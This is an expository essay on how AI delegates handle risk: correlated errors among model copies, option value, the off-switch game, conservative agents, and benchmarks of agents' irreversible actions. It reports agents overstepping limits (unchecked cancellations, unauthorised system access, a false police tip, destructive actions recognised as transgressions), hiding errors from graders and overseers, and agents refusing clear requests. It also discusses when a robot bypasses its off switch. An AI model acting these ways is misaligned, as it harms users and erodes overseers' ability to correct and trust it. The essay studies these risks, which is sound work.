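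An insurer that covers all the users, or a developer who would have to compensate them, does have to care about correlation. Either may be much less risk-averse than an individual, because many shareholders split its losses. Society as a whole also has to care about correlation, especially when many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread over years. For example, a hospital can treat a hundred poisoned patients over a decade much more easily than in one night.

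Limiting how many copies gamble at once protects whoever bears their combined results better than making every copy more risk-averse. Insurers similarly limit how many houses they cover on one stretch of coast. Suppose someone with an α of 0.01 bears the results of gambles that each earn $4 more on average than a safe option, with a standard deviation of $20 and a correlation of 0.1 between any two. One gamble is worth $2 to her. Five or six together are worth $6, the maximum. Eleven are worth nothing, and a hundred are worth −$1,780. A copy that sees only its own choice can't tell whether its gamble is the fifth or the fiftieth, so changing its risk attitude won't make the right number of copies gamble.

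### How often language models err together

Researchers have mostly studied correlated errors by giving different models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

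Copies of one model are more alike than different models are. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 small and medium-sized models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one strong model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Across the benchmarks Chen used, the average correlation between different models ranged from about 0.25 to 0.53.

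*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from different companies. This probably overstates how many flaws the models share. Spiro subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast, so an unexpected event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors on this measure without sharing any misconception.

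Correlation limits what a user can gain by asking for several opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent votes a panel of k models is worth:

k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The denominator is the same term that raises the variance of a correlated total. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for agents that share a base model. So a user does have reason to care about correlation if she relies on one copy to check another.

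These measurements can't go directly into the formula for an insurer's or developer's total, because they concern models answering the same question, while copies of an assistant usually work on different tasks. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that almost all of the correlation between copies came from particular questions that the model consistently got wrong. Once they allowed for the model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated.

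A million copies might therefore have nearly independent results if they work on unrelated tasks, but could fail together if they all meet the same misleading news report. Suppose two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9 when their choices involve the same question and zero otherwise, and that one in ten pairs of choices involves the same question. The average correlation is then 0.09, close to the 0.1 in the rescue example. A fault that affects every task, such as a habit of overestimating the chance of success, would raise the average.

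The chance that everything fails at once can also differ greatly between cases with the same average correlation. Suppose there is a one-in-eleven chance that a shared flaw makes all 100 rescues fail, and that otherwise each succeeds independently 55% of the time. Each rescue still has an even chance of success, and the pairwise correlation is still 0.1. But the chance of saving nobody is about 9%, compared with about 0.1% under the normal approximation.

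Chen found a milder version of this in real models. In one comparison, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because so few problems were involved. In a set of 79 science questions, every model got the same ten wrong when they had to write their own answers, but no question was missed by every model in multiple-choice form. Since an assistant's real tasks rarely come with a list of options, multiple-choice tests may underestimate how often many models fail together.

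### When shared errors do more harm

Correlated errors can make outcomes better or worse. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give an example with two judgements, each wrong 20% of the time. If a task fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with fully shared ones. But if one wrong judgement is enough to make it fail, sharing the errors reduces the failure rate from 36% to 20%. Beaumaster and Schrater prove more generally that positively correlated errors do harm when an extra error does more damage after others have occurred, and help when it does less.

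If one copy writes code and another reviews it, the review gives no protection against mistakes that come from a blind spot they share. But when a program needs every part to work, it is better for the copies to make their mistakes in the same program. If ten copies each write one part of every program, ten mistakes in one program ruin only that program, while one mistake in each of ten programs ruins all ten.

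Beaumaster and Schrater tested the theory in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give one another hints about them. In their version, each player followed one of two hint conventions, and the others had to infer which. Players could act on their inferences or give only hints that were safe under either convention. When a team could make five mistakes before losing, acting on the inferences paid off above about 62% accuracy if errors were independent, and above about 73% if all the observers of a player shared the same errors. In this setting, correlated errors are a reason for the whole team to be more cautious. The disadvantage of shared errors disappeared in games that a single mistake could end, because sharing errors also meant that fewer different players were misread.

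Better models made fewer errors, but their copies were not much better at making up for each other's errors. The error rate on players who had received a hint fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Claude Opus 5.5, while the chance that three copies all misread the same player fell only from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the others usually did too.

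*Algorithmic monoculture* means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire follows the same ranking as the first and chooses from the applicants who remain. An independent evaluator would sometimes notice a good applicant whom the algorithm had undervalued. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

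Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real résumés, where each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of the increase reflects agreement about who is unsuitable, since firms that all ranked applicants perfectly for the same job would reject the same three quarters. Monoculture may also help applicants on average. Kim and colleagues describe an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that firms will fill about as many jobs with or without it, and that applicants who get offers will have more to choose from.

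A monoculture could also spread to people who take advice from the same models. Spiro looked for this among forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, using questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Their forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected given that they were also moving towards the truth. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models because they were much more accurate.

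Using a mixture of models makes simultaneous failures less common, but it can reduce accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of each one, yet no mixture did better than the most accurate model. In the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An insurer or regulator might accept somewhat lower accuracy to avoid everyone failing at once. A user who bears only her own outcome would usually prefer the best model, even if everyone else uses it too.

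## Should irreversible actions make a delegate more risk-averse?

Correlated failures matter mostly to whoever bears the combined result. A single user has a different reason to want caution, because some mistakes are permanent. An assistant can fix a wrong restaurant booking but can't unsend an email. Economists have explained since the 1970s why irreversible choices call for special care even when the decision-maker isn't risk-averse.

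Suppose a company's assistant could close an old supplier account. There is a 70% chance that nobody uses the account, in which case closing it gains the company 10, and a 30% chance that some department still needs it, in which case closing it loses the company 15. The assistant could instead wait a day, at a cost of 1, find out which is true, and close the account only if nobody needs it. Now suppose the supplier would reopen the account on request, so that a mistaken closure would cost only 2 in total.

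| Option | Nobody needs it (70%) | Somebody needs it (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now, permanently | 10 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Wait a day, then decide | 9 | −1 | 6 |
| Close now, reopen if necessary | 10 | −2 | 6.4 |

A risk-neutral assistant waits if the closure is permanent and closes the account at once if the supplier would reopen it. When acting is better than doing nothing, a reliable check is worth making if the expected loss from a mistake (its probability times the loss it would cause) exceeds the loss from checking. The expected loss is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 for the permanent closure and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 for the reversible one. Even a poor check can be worthwhile before a permanent closure. If it never raised a false alarm, it would need to catch only 23% of the mistakes.

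### The value of keeping a choice open

The 4.5 is the *option value* of leaving the account open. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, which considers whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument using a planner who can permanently develop a piece of land now or in a second period. The future benefits of development depend on an unknown, θ, which the planner will learn before the second period.

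Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. If the planner preserves the land for now, the expected benefit is

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

because she can choose the better use once she knows θ. A planner who ignores the chance to learn would replace the uncertain benefits with their averages and calculate

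B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

Waiting is worth at least as much when the planner chooses after learning as when she chooses before, because the extra information can't make her choice worse on average. The difference is the option value. Developing now is worth the same in both cases, so a planner who ignores learning develops too often. Henry proved that this happens even if she is risk-neutral.

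Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to business investment. Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 after the cost of the factory. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth about $773. A firm that built whenever the expected profit was positive would throw away $173. Fisher shows that this is the same option value as in the land example. (Economists also use the term for an older concept that does depend on risk aversion and can be negative.)

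A delegate that can wait for information benefits from a wider spread of outcomes, while a risk-averse delegate dislikes it, though the two can look alike from the outside. Suppose closing the account would gain 16 or lose 29, with the same probabilities as before. Closing it now is still worth 2.5 on average, but the value of waiting rises from 6 to 10.2 because the delegate can take the larger gain and avoid the larger loss.

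### When extra risk aversion helps

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that systems designed to maximise expected utility are structurally biased towards irreversible action because they commit too early. This is true of a system that plans with averages and ignores what it could learn, but not of expected-utility maximisation itself, since the assistant in the example maximises expected value and still waits.

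In this example, extra risk aversion doesn't make up for a delegate's inability to model future learning. An assistant with that limitation would see no point in waiting a day to make the same choice, so it would close the account immediately, for an average gain of 2.5. If it had constant absolute risk aversion with an α above about 0.035, it would leave the account open instead. It would still accept the reversible closure, because the possible loss is much smaller. But if it left the account open, it would never find out whether anybody needs it, and the company would get 0, compared with 2.5 from closing immediately and 6 from checking first.

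Instructing a delegate to accept a worse average outcome in return for less variance helps only if the decision stays under consideration after the delegate declines to act. If the assistant reports that it has left the account open because somebody may need it, the company can check and, if nobody does, close the account the next day. The instruction would therefore do more good if the delegate were also told to report what it held back from doing.

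*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a plan with branches beats a fixed plan only if the agent observes something, before the irreversible outcome, that changes what it should do next. An assistant that closes an account and then watches for complaints has a plan with branches, but it gets no evidence of a mistake until after the loss.

A better reason for extra caution is that the delegate's own model may be wrong. Suppose it believes the supplier will reopen the account, but there is actually a 10% chance the supplier will refuse. Closing now is then worth 6.01 on average, about the same as waiting. If the chance of refusal is higher than about 10%, the assistant should wait. So a delegate that is slightly too confident that it can reverse an action will act when it should check.

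Choosing among many options makes overconfidence worse, because the option with the highest estimate is often one the delegate has overestimated. If ten options are equally good and the delegate's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4, the best-looking option will seem about 6 better than it is, on average. The proper remedy is to lower the estimate, which changes the delegate's beliefs and not its risk attitude. But a delegate rarely knows how large its errors are, so it may need to require a wider margin before acting. The case for a margin is strongest when the action is irreversible, because the delegate can't undo it if later evidence shows it was a mistake.

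### Compounding stakes and ruin

In a long series of choices, each result can change how much the principal has left to risk on the next. In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much of her wealth a gambler should stake if she wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Suppose she can bet repeatedly at even odds and wins each time with probability p. If she stakes a fraction f of her wealth every time, its logarithm grows on average by

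g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is largest when f = 2p − 1. If she wins 60% of the time, she should stake 20%:

| Fraction staked | Growth of average wealth, per bet | Typical growth, per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first loss |

A delegate that was risk-neutral about her final wealth would stake everything every time. After ten bets her average wealth would be 6.2 times what she started with, but all of that average would come from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten. She would have a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

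Paul Samuelson objected in a 1979 essay that this does not prove that a delegate should, whatever its principal wants, be risk-averse when stakes compound. The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is the right aim only for someone with logarithmic utility, however many bets she makes. Someone with square-root utility, like Alice in the bus-ticket example, should stake about 38% each time. Her typical wealth would hardly grow, and over a long series a Kelly bettor would almost certainly finish ahead of her, but she would accept this for the small chance of an enormous win. A more cautious person, with the utility function −1/wealth, should stake only about 10%.

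Samuelson is right, so the Kelly rule does not justify a delegate in overriding its principal's attitude to risk. It does show that few principals can be risk-neutral about everything they own. A delegate must also assess risk over the whole series of its actions. An action with a 1% chance of ruining the principal may look acceptable on its own, but a hundred such actions would have a 63% chance of ruining her.

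Staking twice the right amount wipes out the whole gain, just as buying twice the right number of units of a risky investment does. A small overestimate of the odds can cause this. If the delegate stakes 20% for a principal with logarithmic utility because it thinks she will win 60% of the time, and the true figure is 55%, her typical wealth doesn't grow. Staking half the Kelly amount gives up only about a quarter of the growth, which is a reasonable sacrifice for protection against an overestimate.

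### Letting the principal decide

In the account example, the assistant is unsure of a fact about the world, which it can look up. It may also be unsure what its principal wants, and then the obvious source of information is the principal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models this with a robot that has three options. It can take an action worth U to the human without consulting her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and let her decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise U but is uncertain of its value, which the human knows.

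A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so letting her decide is worth E[max{U, 0}]. The best the robot can do on its own is max{E[U], 0}. These two values have the same form as the calculations for the land, and the difference between them is again an option value. If the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −15, acting is worth 2.5 and letting her decide is worth 7. So even though the robot is risk-neutral about her utility, it has a reason to leave its off switch working.

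The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being fairly rational. If the robot is sure that U is positive, it expects to gain nothing by asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to choose rationally. Suppose she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, whichever decision is right. Letting her decide is then worth 7 − 11.5e, which is better than acting without asking if e is below about 39%. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the action is good, it should act without asking once e exceeds about 7%.

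*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the human communicates her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from them. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about her utilities, and even that uncertainty may not be enough.

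A weakness of this argument is that the robot does the calculation with its own beliefs. A robot that is 95% sure has as much reason to bypass the human when it is wrong as when it is right. In a related criticism, Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in how designers specify the robot's beliefs can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. More risk aversion would help in some of these cases by making the robot less willing to act on its own. But it could also make the robot bypass the human to avoid the risk of human error, so a rule that the human may always intervene is a more dependable safeguard.

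### Conservative agents

Before language models became common, AI safety researchers tried to build caution about irreversible actions directly into agents' objectives. Alexander Turner's *attainable utility preservation* is a well-known example, introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer gives the agent its main reward function R and a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals it might have had. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most it could achieve if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. The agent compares this with what it could achieve after a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences:

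Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent maximises its reward R minus λ times the penalty, usually after dividing the penalty by the total it could achieve on its auxiliary goals from the baseline. Suppose a cleaning robot has two auxiliary goals and could achieve 10 on each by standing still. Driving through a vase would reduce one of these to 4, so the penalty is 6, or 0.3 after dividing by the total of 20. If λ is 1 and the short route through the vase has a reward of 1, that route scores 0.7, and the robot should take any harmless detour with a reward above 0.7.

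*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that the method penalises gains in attainable utility as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring new powers. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that in simple environments, agents penalised this way earned their main reward and avoided side effects without being told what counted as a side effect, even when the auxiliary goals were random.

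Attainable utility preservation penalises breaking a vase even when the outcome is certain, so it is not a form of risk aversion. It works more like a rough estimate of option value for a designer who can't say what people will want later. Its weakness is that λ, the weight on the penalty, has no natural value. The agent breaks things if λ is too small and does nothing useful if it is too large.

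Pessimistic planning is closer to real risk aversion. In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealised agent that keeps a set of plausible world models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across them. They proved that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can hand decisions to a human mentor, which it does less often as it learns.

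Suppose the assistant in the account example has three models, which put the chance that somebody needs the account at 10%, 30% and 60%. Under these models, closing it is worth 7.5, 2.5 and −5 respectively, and waiting to find out is worth 8, 6 and 3. The pessimist and a risk-neutral assistant that weights the models equally would both wait. They differ only if checking is impossible, in which case the risk-neutral assistant closes the account, for an average gain of about 1.7, and the pessimist leaves it open.

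### How current agents treat irreversible actions

Language-model agents have no explicit λ, so researchers have to test how they treat irreversible actions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. When the search displayed one reservation and a total count of two, 36 earlier models went ahead with the cancellation or a similar irreversible action in 54% of runs. When it displayed both, they did so in 20%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always looked at the second record and never acted without asking which one the user meant.

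Thirteen of the earlier agents also faced a version with a tool that could undo the action. In one set of tasks, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when they could undo the result, which is consistent with option value. But of the 12 agents that acted after a search had mentioned a second record, 11 told the user about it in at most half of those cases. Being able to undo an action helps little if the user doesn't know that it may need undoing, and some losses grow until she notices. If the assistant in the account example reported the doubt only half the time, and the company otherwise lost the full 15, closing now would be worth 4.45 on average instead of 6.4, and waiting would be better.

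Other experiments also found that agents acted before checking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should carry out one task and decline or query the other. An agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. A typical failure was cancelling a flight before discovering that the replacement wasn't available. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), most of the agents' failures came from impossible actions that a query about the current state would have exposed. None of the self-monitoring designs tested led agents to check first, though the study used only 50 tasks.

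An agent's own notes can also make it less cautious. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then gave it the note in simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took irreversible actions without the necessary check in less than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%. The notes also led agents to skip checks that didn't require asking the user. A transcript of the original conversation had a smaller effect in most cases, partly because the agents had usually recorded a remark about one chore as a general rule.

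These agents were almost perfectly careful until they concluded from a note that the user didn't want care. They then misjudged how far that permission extended, which is hard to describe as having too little risk aversion.

Zhao and colleagues also tried something close to a general increase in caution by adding a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised. With this line, 7 of the 36 earlier agents still acted when one record matched and held back when two did, but 16 acted on at most a quarter of clear requests. Better training seems able to reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 takes fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7 and also refuses fewer reasonable requests, which a simple increase in risk aversion could not achieve. However, Anthropic found that its later model Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive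 actions to achieve a user's goals, with internal signs that it recognised them as transgressions.

No risk attitude protects the principal from a danger that the delegate has no reason to suspect. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop where the customer search returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. A search that required the customer's street before revealing any account prevented this. Among 13 earlier agents, it did so without reducing the number of tasks completed, as long as the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully.

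*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 90% of the destructive tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, have no confirmation step on the server. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and asking the user only about those in the three least reversible classes. It warns against treating reversibility as a substitute for severity, since an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Restoring an old copy of a file can also erase a colleague's later work.

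Users seem to draw a similar distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students using an AI agent lost trust and wanted confirmation after a task that committed them to something outside the conversation, but not after the task with the highest stakes. The two tasks differed in several ways, so irreversibility may not fully explain the result.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Option value favours waiting only if the opportunity will still be there. Suppose the supplier account has a 50% chance of renewing overnight, which would lock the company in for another year. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 7 − 1 = 2.5, the same as closing the account now. If renewal is any more likely, the assistant should close the account without finding out whether anybody needs it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that one should invest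 when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

Both sides of a decision can be irreversible. The OECD notes that spending on specialised equipment, such as a fishing fleet, is as hard to recover as a lost natural resource. A government that delays a climate policy avoids sinking money into equipment it may not need, but it may lose an ecosystem in the meantime. It can't decide which to protect from option value alone. The preference for flexibility can also fail when the choice is how much to invest rather than whether to. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this preference holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not for someone very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

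Gathering information can close off an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in settings where they can't change something after reading it, so the first step that seems careful is the irreversible one. For example, an assistant that opens a sealed bid to check it may no longer be allowed to amend its own bid.

Asking the principal takes her time and attention even when nothing is urgent. If there were only a 5% chance that somebody needed the supplier account, a check would prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, less than the loss of 1 from checking, so the assistant should close the account without asking, even though the closure is permanent. Three of the earlier agents that Zhao and colleagues tested acted too rarely, on only 8%, 23% and 44% of requests when a single record matched and there was nothing to clarify.

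Unnecessary questions can also make the necessary ones less useful. A user who gets fifty approval requests a day will start approving them without reading them. This raises her error rate, which gives the robot less reason to consult her in the off-switch calculation. Or she may tell the assistant to stop asking, as users did in experiments by Liang and colleagues after a single question about a minor chore.

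## Should errors that are hard to detect make a delegate more risk-averse?

Some mistakes are easy to correct but hard to notice. Suppose an assistant can reorganise a company's software subscriptions. There is a 90% chance that it gets everything right, which saves the company $100. Otherwise, the company pays $10 a day for an unused subscription until somebody notices. The assistant could instead cancel one subscription that is obviously unused, which is certain to save $50.

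Let d be the chance each day that somebody notices the mistake, and T the average number of days until they do. The mistake lasts at least one day, and then with probability 1 − d the wait starts again, so

T = 1 + (1 − d)T

which gives T = 1/d. A mistake therefore costs $10/d on average, and the full job is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10/d = 90 − 1/d

| Average time until somebody notices | Average cost of a mistake | Worth of the full job |
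|---|---|---|
| 2 days (d = 1/2) | $20 | $88 |
| 10 days (d = 1/10) | $100 | $80 |
| 40 days (d = 1/40) | $400 | $50 |
| 60 days (d = 1/60) | $600 | $30 |

A risk-neutral assistant should do the full job if the company checks its bills closely, but take the certain $50 if a mistake would last more than 40 days on average. The chance of a mistake and the assistant's risk attitude are the same in both cases, so slow detection changes its choice only by making the mistake more expensive.

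A risk-averse company has a further reason to avoid the full job, because some mistakes would last far longer than the average. If the company has constant absolute risk aversion with an α of 0.001 per dollar, its risk premium for the job is about 70 cents when mistakes last two days on average and about $91 when they last sixty. An assistant that uses the company's α takes this into account without becoming more risk-averse than the company.

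### Errors missing from the record

Poor detection also makes a delegate seem more reliable than it is. If users notice only a fifth of an assistant's errors, an observed error rate of 1% means a true rate of 5%. Suppose each task saves $10 and an error costs $500. Each task then seems to gain $5 on average but actually loses $15.

A principal who sees few recorded errors may give the assistant more freedom. If the assistant learns from the same record, which leaves out undetected errors, it becomes as overconfident as she is. Both would choose correctly if they knew the true error rate, so they need a better estimate of it.

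Two independent checks can provide an estimate of the total number of errors. Suppose users report 20 errors, and an auditor checking the same work finds 30, including 6 that users had reported. Users noticed a fifth of the errors the auditor found, so their 20 reports suggest a total of about 100. This estimate will be too low if users and the auditor tend to notice the same errors, which seems likely when some errors are obvious and others subtle.

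Developers can also undercount errors when they search for them deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

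That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of whether a search would find unknown ones. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four. Claude may also have missed errors because it shares blind spots with the models it was reviewing.

### Steady gains and hidden disasters

A track record can mislead people even when they notice every error, if the errors are rare and very harmful. Investors call the risk of rare, large losses *tail risk*. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) study fund managers who take on tail risk to look skilled.

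Suppose safe bonds pay 4% a year. A manager with no skill puts a fund's money into them and sells insurance against an event with a 10% chance of happening each year, such as a sharp fall in the stock market, promising to hand over the whole fund if it happens. If buyers pay a fair price, the fund grows by about 15.6% in a year without the event and loses everything otherwise. The average return is still 4%, but the manager has a 59% chance of five excellent years in a row.

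An investor should learn little from those five years. Suppose she initially thinks the manager is equally likely to be a fraud of this kind or a genius who never has a bad year. After five good years she should be only 63% confident that he is a genius, and she would need 28 good years to be 95% confident. If the chance of disaster is 1% each year, five good years should raise her confidence from 50% to just 51%.

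Foster and Young show that under any fee structure with no penalty for underperformance, unskilled managers can earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled managers. Their later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, finds that delaying bonuses or taking them back after a loss doesn't solve the problem unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. No pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their past returns alone.

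An AI delegate can build the same kind of record without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a coding assistant skips a slow backup before each software update. This saves $1 of computing time but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing data worth $5,000. Skipping the backup loses a net $4 per update on average, but the first 100 updates have a 90% chance of all going well. A developer who rewarded the assistant only for results would probably teach it to skip backups.

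Making the assistant more risk-averse wouldn't help if it estimated the risk from those 100 updates. They all saved $1, so their variance is zero, and the risk premium is zero however large α is. Risk aversion can even make hidden tail risk more attractive. A cautious investor has more reason than a bold one to choose a fund that seems to earn a steady 15.6% instead of an honest fund that has bad years.

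The better remedy is to look at what the assistant does as well as its results, as Foster and Young propose for fund managers. If a log showed that the assistant had skipped a backup, the principal could see the danger after a single update.

### Multiplying the penalty

Courts face a similar problem when they can punish only the wrongdoers they catch. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm done if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. The total should be the harm divided by the probability of being held liable. If a factory causes $100,000 of harm and courts hold it liable a quarter of the time, they should charge it $400,000 each time they do. The factory then pays an average of $100,000 per incident, so it has reason to spend up to that amount to prevent the harm.

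The same rule can correct the scores that developers use in training. Suppose a grader notices a fifth of an assistant's errors, each of which does 100 of harm. The assistant can take either of two actions that gain 10, one with a 5% chance of an error and one with a 20% chance:

| Chance of an error | True average value | Score if each noticed error costs 100 | Score if each noticed error costs 500 | Score if every error costs 500 |
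|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 9 | 5 | −15 |
| 20% | −10 | 6 | −10 | −90 |

If the grader deducts 100 points for each error it notices, an assistant that maximises its score will take both actions. If the grader deducts 500, the assistant will take only the first, which is the right choice. The larger penalty makes up for the errors the grader misses, so that the score matches the true average value, but it doesn't make the assistant risk-averse.

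The last column shows a delegate that already counts the harm from every error, noticed or not, and then multiplies it by five because errors are hard to detect. It refuses a worthwhile action because it has counted the same harm five times. So the multiplier belongs in a score that counts only the errors that are noticed, and a delegate that cares about the harm itself shouldn't use it.

Even in a training score, the multiplier can make the assistant too cautious if the assistant is risk-averse about the score. With an α of 0.005 per point, the assistant would value the first action at about 3.6 points if every error carried a 100-point penalty. If a fifth of errors carried a 500-point penalty and the rest carried none, it would value the same action at about −11 points and refuse it.

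A large penalty can also encourage an assistant to hide its errors. If the penalty is 500 whether the assistant confesses or is caught, and it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, it does better to stay silent and lose 100 on average. Polinsky and Shavell's rule implies that the penalty for a reported error should be only the harm done, because a reported error has no chance of escaping notice. That harm is smaller if the assistant reports the error early. In the subscription example, a mistake costs $10 if the assistant reports it on the first day, but may cost $600 if the assistant leaves it for the company to find.

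### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. When it reached a page with a police tip form, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the killer.

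Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips. This saved investigators from wasting time on it, but also meant no detective would follow it up and discover the mistake. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records.

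The tip seems to have done little harm, but a flawed process can keep making errors until somebody stops it. Suppose people notice each error with probability s and stop the process at the first one they notice. The process then makes 1/s errors on average. If people notice a fifth of errors, they will stop the process after five errors on average, and they may not know about the other four.

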